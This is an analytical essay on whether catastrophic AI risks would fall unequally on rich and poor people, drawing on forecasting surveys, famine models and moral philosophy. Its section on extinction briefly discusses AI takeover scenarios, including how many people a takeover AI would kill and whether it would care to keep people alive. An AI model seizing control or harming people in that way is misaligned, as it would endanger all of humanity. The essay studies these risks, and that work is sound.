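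The record of earlier disasters applies best to engineered disease, because a virus made with AI would still spread through homes and workplaces and people would still need vaccines. The record is a fair guide to recovery from cyberattacks but a poor guide to who will be attacked, because attackers, unlike floods and smog, can seek out victims who can pay. Protection from AI weapons depends more on the strength of a person's country than on their income. A partial loss of control over AI may be most like severe warming, since both could interrupt supplies that rich and poor people need.

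Personal wealth also protects people less from most of these dangers than it did from the flood in Mumbai, where a family could move to higher ground. Governments and large organizations hold much of the useful protection. A rich family in a weakly defended country can buy a generator and keep some of its savings abroad, but it can't buy its own air defenses or vaccine factory.

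## How much of the danger is extinction

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, while a catastrophe that left survivors could kill mostly poor people. How unequal the danger from AI is overall therefore depends partly on how likely extinction is. Many published forecasts don't help to settle this, because they combine extinction with outcomes that leave people alive.

### Forecasts that separate the two

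The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked its 169 participants to estimate separately the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period and the chance that it would cause extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. The participants were experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics in the near future. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives these median answers for the period up to 2100. The last row is the chance of killing more than 10 percent minus the chance of extinction, since the first would normally include the second.

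| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of people | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10 percent but leaves survivors | about 1.75% | about 9% |

Subtracting medians is a rough method, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But both groups evidently thought that most AI catastrophes of this size would leave survivors. They disagreed much more about how likely these outcomes were, and the experts' figure for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'.

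Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction, a fifth of the chance they gave AI. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out or the governments give up. Participants who feared extinction by AI imagined something that might not stop, such as an AI cooling the planet for its own purposes or several AI systems killing people as they fought over resources. Others doubted that an AI could kill everyone or would have a reason to.

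*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far and their views on the dangers of this century, so the experts' better forecast gives little reason to trust them more about extinction.

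Faster progress may still be a reason to raise both groups' estimates. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to do all human work cheaply, or to transform the economy to a similar degree, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The higher figures are probably a better starting point for anyone who now expects such AI well before 2070.

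### What counts as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophes again between May 19 and June 10, 2026, this time without a separate question on extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Some participants doubted that a disaster would get this large, because smaller ones might first frighten governments into acting.

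The experts' answers in 2022 implied that a quarter of these catastrophes would be extinctions. At that proportion, the chance of extinction with rapid progress would be about 2.5 percent, but no one knows whether the proportion has stayed the same.

In the same survey, the estimated risk depended heavily on the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, a threshold that a single plane crash could meet. The median expert gave only a 5 percent chance, even with rapid progress, that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

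The Delphi survey's threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or about one person in 8,000, lies between these two. Damage to society could also qualify, though it has no obvious equivalent in deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question combines extinction with outcomes that people would survive, so the answers give no separate estimate for extinction. The median answer was 5 percent, and the average was 16.2 percent because some researchers gave much higher numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, which suggests that the result did not come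 from people who were already very worried about AI. It may also mean that people say 5 percent when they have little idea.

Newspapers could easily report that figure as a 5 percent chance that everyone dies, though disempowered people would still be alive. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When organizers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

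Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction. For the other three-quarters of cases, where some people survive, Greenblatt estimates in notes for Redwood Research that an average of about 35 percent of people would die. About half of the expected deaths would therefore occur in cases with survivors, where the deaths could be unequally distributed.

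This estimate depends mostly on whether the AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A commenter on the same notes puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Levin objects on different grounds in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, arguing that people would fight back rather than die passively as AI industry spread. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If Levin is right, few people would die in the cases that left survivors, so nearly all the expected deaths from a takeover would come from extinction, which would fall on everyone.

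### Who would starve after a nuclear war

Research on nuclear war gives some idea of who would die in a worldwide catastrophe that left survivors. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Soot from burning cities would spread around the world in the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years.

In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues modeled six nuclear wars that would produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They used a climate model to estimate the change in weather, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have after its stores ran out. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, feed people half of the grain that now goes to livestock, and give each survivor 1,911 calories a day. They also assumed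 that everyone left without this ration would die by the end of the second year, so a country of 10 million people with enough food for 4 million would lose 6 million.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve between 255 million and 2.5 billion people, according to Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people*. A war between the United States and Russia, with strikes on several of their allies and on China, could kill 360 million people directly and starve 5 billion more. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates about 17,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over a century, but only about 1,100 after accounting for the famine, because so many of the people who would have developed cancer would already be dead.

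These deaths would not follow income closely. Britain would lose a larger share of its food than India, which is much poorer but nearer the equator. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, France would do fairly well in the smaller wars because it could eat the food it normally exports. Australia could feed its people even after the largest war, since it would depend mainly on wheat, which would grow relatively well there in a cooler climate. New Zealand, where some billionaires planned to flee, could also feed itself.

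Money matters so little in these results partly because Xia and colleagues assumed that countries could not buy food from one another. If some trade continued, rich countries could outbid poor ones. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) models a much smaller shock, the loss of India's rice. Adaptation cut losses by an average of 14.2 percent in the most developed countries but raised them by an average of 4.8 percent in the least developed. It worked better after a loss of Ukrainian wheat, reducing losses in most of the affected countries. Income may therefore decide who goes hungry in a moderate food crisis, while farmland and climate may matter more in one severe enough to stop trade.

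The model also doesn't cover who within a country would get the rations. If Britain had food for only some of its people, officials, soldiers and the rich would probably get it, and prisoners and nursing home patients might not.

The size of the famine is uncertain too. *Extinction of the human species* reviews work by another group of climate scientists, who expect less soot and a milder famine. But *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that bombed countries would make less fertilizer and pesticide, which would reduce harvests further. The review of extinction risks considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. If so, billions of people could die while hundreds of millions survived, and survival would depend a lot on where people lived.

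### One person's risk

An example with invented numbers shows how extinction and lesser catastrophes combine. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and that at most one of the two can happen. Suppose also that 80 percent of the people killed in the lesser catastrophe are from the poorer half of the world.

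Out of every 100 people, the lesser catastrophe would kill eight of the 50 poorer ones and two of the 50 richer ones. If it happened, a poorer person would have a 16 percent chance of dying and a richer person a 4 percent chance. Their total risks would be:

- Poorer person: 1% + (4% × 16%) = 1.64%
- Richer person: 1% + (4% × 4%) = 1.16%

In this example, a lesser catastrophe is four times as likely as extinction, and it kills poorer people at four times the rate of richer people. Yet a poorer person's total risk of death is only about 1.4 times a richer person's, because extinction, which kills everyone, accounts for 71 percent of the expected deaths.

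If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent instead, and the lesser catastrophe is unchanged, the poorer person's risk falls to 0.74 percent and the richer person's to 0.26 percent. The poorer person is then almost three times as likely to die, and extinction accounts for only 20 percent of the expected deaths. The absolute gap between their risks is 0.48 percentage points in both cases, because extinction adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

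Extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths when its probability is higher than the probability of the lesser catastrophe multiplied by the share of people that catastrophe would kill. In the example, this threshold is 0.4 percent. The superforecasters in the tournament gave extinction a probability of 0.38 percent and the AI experts gave it 3 percent, so informed estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

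The superforecasters and experts also forecast lesser AI catastrophes. If each of these killed a tenth of humanity, extinction would account for about two-thirds of the deaths that superforecasters expected from AI and about three-quarters of those that experts expected. If they killed 30 percent on average, the shares would fall to about 42 and 53 percent. The 16 superforecasters and five experts who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower figures for extinction, 0.088 and 0.24 percent respectively. On their forecasts, catastrophes with survivors would cause most of the deaths even if each killed only a tenth of humanity, though these groups were small.

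Disasters that kill a million people add little to the average person's risk of death. Even if one were certain to happen, it would add only about 0.0125 percentage points, an eighth of what a 0.1 percent chance of extinction adds. Such disasters matter much more in estimates of how many catastrophes are likely or how much money people might lose.

The more people a catastrophe kills, the less its deaths can also be concentrated among the poor. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could in principle kill only people in the poorer half, but one that killed 90% would have to kill at least 80% of the richer half.

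## What unequal risk implies for moral priorities

Two dangers can have the same expected number of deaths and still seem unequally bad. Imagine three dangers to a town of 1,000 people, each of which would kill ten of them on average:

- Concentrated: 100 people each have a 10 percent chance of dying, and the other 900 are safe.
- Scattered: all 1,000 people each have a 1 percent chance of dying.
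- All-or-nothing: there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 people die together.

In the concentrated and scattered cases, the deaths are independent, meaning one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chance of dying. A polluting plant beside a poor district is roughly a concentrated danger, and extinction is an all-or-nothing one.

| | Concentrated | Scattered | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
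| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Variance of the death toll | 9 | 9.9 | 9,900 |
| Equal chances beforehand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal outcomes afterwards | No | No | Yes |

The variance is the average squared distance from ten deaths, so it is large when the toll could be very far from ten.

Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to fear any of these three dangers more than the others. Someone who values equal chances (ex ante equality) will like the concentrated danger least. Someone who values equal outcomes (ex post equality) will prefer the all-or-nothing danger, because everyone in the town shares the same fate, while the other two would probably leave about ten people dead and 990 alive. But someone averse to catastrophe will think the all-or-nothing danger by far the worst, even though it does best on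 both kinds of equality, because it is the only one that could realistically wipe out the town.

### Equal chances or equal outcomes

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond made the best-known argument for caring about chances, using an example about a prize. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* gives a version about a kidney. Annabelle and Beatrice will both die without a transplant, and the hospital has only one kidney. The doctor could give it to Annabelle or toss a coin. One woman dies either way, and neither has a better claim. Anyone who thinks the doctor should toss the coin must care about something besides how many people die and how well off the survivors are.

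But people's prospects can't be all that matters. In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009) imagines that the climate is about to change so that either people near the equator suffer and people near the poles gain, or the reverse. The world ends up much worse off in both cases, but because nobody knows who will lose, nobody's prospects look worse beforehand. Someone who looked only at prospects would have to call the change harmless. They would have to say the same of an AI that was certain to enrich half of humanity and ruin the other half, if no one could tell which half they would be in.

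Fleurbaey's own method is to find, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels. Suppose an outcome in which Ann has 4 units of well-being and Bob has none is only as good as one in which both have 1. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the 4 units is then still worth only 1, even if the coin is fair. If the coin instead gave 4 units to both of them or to neither, it would be worth 2, the average of 4 and 0. The method therefore favors shared fates. It ranks the all-or-nothing danger as the least bad for the town, and the scattered danger as very slightly better than the concentrated one.

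Fleurbaey replies to Diamond that if a fair chance is good for people, the measure of their well-being should already include it. He concedes that a full theory would have to explain how.

### Why equal risks can mean more deaths at once

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe, even when only two people are at risk.

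1. Alice has a 20 percent chance of dying and Ben has none. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, and the two can't both die.
2. A new safety rule moves half of Alice's risk to Ben. Each now has a 10 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is still 0.2.
3. If their risks are independent, the chance that both die is now 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.
4. The chance that nobody dies has also risen, from 80 to 81 percent, while the chance of exactly one death has fallen from 20 to 18 percent.

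Sharing the risk equally has made it more likely that both people die and more likely that neither does. Someone who prefers the equal arrangement must accept a small chance of two deaths in return for a slightly better chance of none, and someone averse to catastrophe must refuse. In general, if the two people's chances of dying are *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger, moving an amount *d* from the first person to the second raises the chance that both die by *d* × (*p* − *q* − *d*). This is always positive if the person who started in more danger doesn't end up in less danger than the other.

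Many such transfers would turn the town's concentrated danger into its scattered one. Equalizing the risk in this way would raise the variance only slightly, from 9 to 9.9. The variance is 9,900 in the all-or-nothing case because everyone dies together.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) examined deaths linked in this way in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In their example, one person has a 50 percent chance of dying and the other a 25 percent chance, and both die in 12.5 percent of cases. If a policy gives each a 37.5 percent chance, the chance that both die could be anything from zero to 37.5 percent, depending on how the two risks are linked. Keeney's conflict is certain to arise only if the risks are independent, or if sharing them doesn't make the two deaths less likely to coincide. Alice and Ben could avoid it by tossing a coin to decide who takes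 the whole 20 percent risk. Each would then have a 10 percent chance of dying, and they still couldn't both die.

If every hospital used the same diagnostic AI model, rich and poor patients might face the same risk from its faults, but one fault could harm patients everywhere on the same day. Using several different models could keep each patient's risk the same while making such widespread harm much less likely.

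### Whether large disasters deserve extra weight

One argument for giving extra weight to large catastrophes is that the harm to survivors can grow faster than the death toll. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a remote village with two doctors that would struggle to replace them. Either doctor's death would be a tragedy, but if both died, the village would also be left without care. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point by comparing a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million Americans with the certain loss of 200, which has the same expected death toll. He thinks the country should deal with the unlikely disaster first, because losing two-thirds of its people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

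But dying together can also be better for the people at risk. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up, but if they all fly together, none of them will have to mourn the others.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 survey results on choices of this kind. In 13 of them, most people preferred to risk the larger disaster, often because they disliked condemning anyone to certain death. Only three showed aversion to catastrophe, and three were mixed. Wording also had a large effect. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programs against a disease by how many people would die, 78 percent chose the gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When they described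 the same programs by how many would be saved, 72 percent chose the certain result. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are a weak guide to what people think about extinction.

Fleurbaey rejects giving extra weight to large disasters. He argues that if everyone is sure to share the same fate, the whole population is in the position of one person taking a risk, and should judge it as that person would. He suspects that aversion to catastrophe seems attractive only because people worry that a disaster for one generation could prevent later ones from existing. Extinction would do that, though a plane crash would not. Fleurbaey's method can't be used to judge how bad that would be, because it assumes a fixed set of people and so can't compare a future in which later generations are born with one in which they aren't.

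### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple version adds up the square roots of people's well-being, *w*:

value = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. If a person with 80 units of well-being loses 10, the total falls by √80 − √70, or about 0.58. If a person with 20 units loses 10, it falls by √20 − √10, or about 1.31, so the same loss counts about 2.3 times as much for the poorer person. A formula that flattened more quickly than the square root would give the poor even more priority. Any formula in which each added unit of well-being counts for less supports protecting poor people first from lost wages, wrongful arrests and mistaken welfare denials.

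Deaths are a harder case for prioritarianism. A fall in well-being from 80 to zero lowers the total by 8.94, and a fall from 20 to zero lowers it by 4.47, so the richer person's death counts as twice as bad. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would count it as four times as bad. Prioritarianism reduces the extra weight given to the richer person's death but doesn't remove it, because people with good lives have more to lose by dying.

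One solution is to count the years people have already lived, since those aren't lost when they die. Suppose the poorer person has had 20 units of well-being so far and the richer person 80, and each would have 20 more if they lived. The poorer person's death then lowers the total by √40 − √20, or 1.85, and the richer person's by √100 − √80, or 1.06. But this works only if their futures are not too different. If the richer person could expect more than about 37 more units, the richer person's death would again count for more.

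Many people would reject any rule that values a rich person's life above a poor person's. They could count every death equally and give priority to the poor only for harms that people survive. Standard cost-benefit analysis already counts deaths equally. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each life that a rule was expected to save at about $8 million.

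People can also be worse off because they are in more danger. Stefánsson imagines that Ahmed has a 50 percent chance of surviving the year and Bogart a 67 percent chance, and that a single treatment could raise either man's chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whoever gets it, but Stefánsson would treat Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to live. Prioritarians can agree with him if they apply their formula to people's expected well-being, but not if they apply it to outcomes, since each man would be equally well off if he survived.

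The main objection to Stefánsson rests on a principle called State Dominance, which implies that one choice can't be better than another if its outcome is no better however things turn out. One woman dies whichever way the doctor's coin lands, so on this principle tossing it is no better than giving Annabelle the kidney. Stefánsson thinks the principle is wrong because it would stop governments from properly respecting what people want.

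### Who gains and who agreed

All these rankings depend on who might die, but not on who chose the danger or who profits from it. A test pilot and a child who lives under the flight path might have the same chance of dying in a crash, but only the pilot accepted the risk and gets paid for it. Keeney noted in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* that with power plants and other large projects, a small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the benefits.

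Philosophers distinguish option luck, which is the result of a gamble someone could have declined, from brute luck, which is everything else. *Egalitarianism, option luck* discusses smokers who fall ill as a possible case of option luck, though the line between the two kinds is hard to draw in practice. Someone who hands their savings to an AI trading program and loses them has had bad option luck. Dying because a company on another continent lost control of its AI would be brute luck for nearly everyone, including most rich people.

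If nobody could endanger another person without permission, no one could drive. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that people have a claim not to be put at risk by others, but he thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also use roads, ambulances and delivered goods.

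By this standard, a risk can be unfair even if everyone faces the same chance of death. A 1 percent chance of extinction could be acceptable to impose on some people and not on others. An investor in an AI company might become very rich if all goes well. A farmer in Chad would need a real prospect of benefit, such as better medicine or higher crop yields, before anyone could claim the risk worked to her advantage. Even then, the system might be unfair if she got very little and the investor got a great deal.

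The people who decide may also want to take more risk than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An elderly billionaire might see advanced AI as their only hope of living another century and care little about what happens to humanity after that.

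A ban on advanced AI would also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If AI could have found a cure for a patient's cancer, the patient might die because of the ban.

### What delay could cost the worst off

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but the patient will die without it.

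In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is now. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a year, and someone who kept that chance for good would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

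(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. The calculation compares only launching now with never launching, but people could wait while researchers made the AI safer. His later models include that option and account for most people's unwillingness to risk their remaining years for an even chance of doubling them. In these models, the best choice is usually to wait no more than a few years, and often to pause briefly once the AI exists, when researchers can test the real system. The wait is much longer if the danger is very high and safety research is slow.

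The best time to launch also differs between people. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner, because they may not live to see a later launch. The poor should too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Suppose again that AI would add 20 years to a life expectancy of 40. By his formula, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent for a rich person whose life was already about as good as AI could make it, and 67 percent for a poor person whose life would become twice as good. Giving priority to the worse off would therefore be a reason to launch sooner.

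Although people in poor countries are younger on average, they also die younger, and Bostrom finds that they have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries.

This argument depends on how Bostrom counts years of life. If a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and it would be better to wait longer. Bostrom rejects this view because a healthy life in a much better world could be worth living at any age. He also rejects the idea that people have a stronger claim simply because they have lived fewer years so far. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old would both die at 30, and one dose of a drug could keep either alive until 50, Bostrom thinks the 10-year-old has no better claim to it. Comparing the length of their whole lives would give them equal claims.

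The case is weakest in assuming that poor people would get the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but leaves that question aside. Covid-19 vaccines reached most people in rich countries within a year, but hardly anyone in the poorest ones. If the poor person in the example had only a one-in-four chance of getting the longer and better life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 67 to 33 percent, the same as for the rich person. The poor would still have a strong interest in AI that cured diseases, but no more reason than the rich to accept the risk of an early launch.

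The comparison with surgery also overlooks consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping others from having it, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Launching one because a dying man wants to try it would endanger his healthy neighbor's children. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

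Bostrom replies to part of this by noting that grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, just as grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by moving research to secret military projects or less careful countries. None of his models includes people who have not been born yet. A reply in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends this omission as a way to study one part of ethics at a time, not as a complete account.

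### People who may never be born

Longtermists think ignoring future people means ignoring most of what matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the war that killed everyone would prevent all future generations. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made humanity more likely to survive.

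Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. One would lower the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. The other would save 10 million people in poor countries who would otherwise die of a disease made with AI. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction program would save 8 million of them on average, so the disease program looks better, and it also helps people who are worse off. But if 800 billion people would be born in later centuries, the extinction program would also save 800 million future lives on average. That number is so large that the distribution of deaths among people alive today would hardly affect the choice.

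One objection is that people who never exist don't lose anything. On this view, extinction is bad only for the 8 billion people who die, because no one would be left to miss the future. But most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, which seems to mean that the interests of possible people count for something.

Another objection is that counting so many future lives would justify almost anything, including taking food from a million poor people to make extinction even slightly less likely. Longtermists can answer that people have rights that no total benefit can override. But such rights only limit what governments may do to the poor, and don't require governments to spend anything on helping them.

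The number of future lives is also very uncertain. Preventing extinction by AI this century saves later generations only if nothing else kills humanity soon afterwards. If wars or engineered diseases would probably do so within a few hundred years, far fewer lives depend on what people do about AI. Someone who gives priority to the worse off may also doubt that future people should come first, since they may be much richer than anyone alive today. That is a good reason not to make poor people pay for luxuries their descendants will enjoy, but a weaker reason to ignore whether those descendants will live at all.

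### What each view would put first

Most of the views differ on which of the two programs to choose. The table is based on the assumption that the people threatened by the disease would otherwise live about as long as anyone else.

| What matters most | Program it favors | Other AI priorities it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of expected deaths | Disease, by 10 million lives to 8 million | Whatever saves most lives for the money |
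| Equal chances | Disease | Protecting people in the most danger, such as neighbors of polluting data centers |
| Equal outcomes | Disease | Vaccines and compensation for those who would otherwise lose out |
| Priority for the worse off | Disease, if every death counts equally | Preventing lost wages and wrongful arrests among the poor |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Extinction | Making sure that one fault can't harm everyone at once |
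| Future generations | Extinction | Preventing a dictatorship that could last for centuries |
| Avoiding delay | Either, if it doesn't hold up useful AI for long | Faster safety research and wide access to medical AI |
| Consent and fair exchange | Neither in particular | A share of the gains, and a say, for everyone at risk |

Extinction would kill 800 times as many people as the disease, so even a slight aversion to catastrophe would be enough to favor the extinction program. For example, it would be enough to treat a disaster's badness as proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 1.04, instead of to the number of deaths itself.

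The views agree more about measures that reduce one danger without increasing another. Guarding a powerful model against theft would make both extinction and an engineered epidemic less likely. Faster safety research should appeal even to people who care most about the harm from delay, because in Bostrom's models AI is worth launching soon if it quickly becomes safe. Consent would still matter, but people agree more readily to a smaller risk.

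People who share a moral view may still choose differently because they disagree about the facts. Suppose the extinction program would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction. On the superforecasters' estimate of that risk, the program would save about 3 million living people on average, and someone who counted expected deaths would choose the disease program. On the AI experts' estimate, it would save 24 million, and the same person would choose the extinction program even if they gave no weight to future generations.

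## Telling the public who is at risk

Campaigners who want governments to act on AI need to describe its dangers to people who may never have thought about them. Some present AI as a threat to everyone, while others stress the harm to people who are already poor or powerless. But warnings of extinction could make people forget the harm AI does now, and focusing on the disadvantaged could let everyone else feel safe. Researchers have tested for the first effect in studies about AI, and for the second mostly in studies about Covid-19.

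### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The journal Nature made the distraction claim in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the Washington Post ran a similar article a week later. The claim could mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about problems like biased software, or that governments and funders spend less time and money on those problems.

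Hoes and Gilardi tested how reading about AI affects people's worries in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third 4,800 from the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

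The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be due to chance. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Oddly, they thought both would have about the same impact if they happened, so a ten-point scale may be a poor way to measure how people compare very large losses.

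One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The third, larger experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

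These experiments show what people think just after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. They also can't show effects on laws or budgets. People filling in a survey can worry more about every risk at once, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented harms.

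Another version of the claim is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from present harm, but doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent. To test this, researchers could count grants, hearings and enforcement cases on AI bias before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, but it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had come out only six months earlier.

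Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. But most readers can imagine losing their own job, so the result doesn't show that they would be as concerned about harm to poorer people.

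### How people react to unequal harm

The best-known evidence that such messages can backfire comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions* (Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal et al., 2022), 1,505 white US residents were asked to read one of three articles in the fall of 2020. The control article described infections in the general population. The second reported that racial minorities had a disproportionate share of infections and deaths, and the third added that long-standing inequalities in health care had contributed.

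Support for masks, distancing and other precautions averaged 4.29 out of 5 among people who read the control article, 4.15 among those who read about the disparities, and 4.05 among those who also read about their causes. Only the article on causes reduced people's fear of the virus and their empathy for those most vulnerable to it. The researchers had thought an explanation might help. They suggest that white readers instead took it to mean that the pattern was likely to last and so unlikely to affect them.

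The drop of 0.24 points is modest, and most readers still supported the precautions. The drop may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers adjusted for how much people knew about the causes of the disparities. The article on causes had increased that knowledge, and people who knew more were more supportive of precautions, so the adjustment removes one way the article might have raised support.

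Prejudice may explain much of the reaction. In *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, Stephens-Dougan (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 591 white Americans and found that information about Black deaths had no effect on average. But among people who considered Black people lazier and less intelligent than white people, the information raised the estimated share who thought masks unimportant from 46 to 75 percent. Among those who held neither view, it lowered the share who saw stay-at-home orders as a threat to their rights, from 31 to 21 percent.

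These effects are large, but the evidence for them is thin. Only 26 percent of the sample, or about 150 people, held at least one of the two stereotypes, and the study used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result to count as significant. A later correction reported larger margins of error. MIT's *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities* describes a bigger survey, of 3,961 American adults, that gives some support to the general pattern. The political scientists Allison Harell and Evan Lieberman told some participants that Black Americans were dying at 2.5 times the rate of white Americans. Among white people, this lowered support for public health measures in those with racial bias and raised it in those with less.

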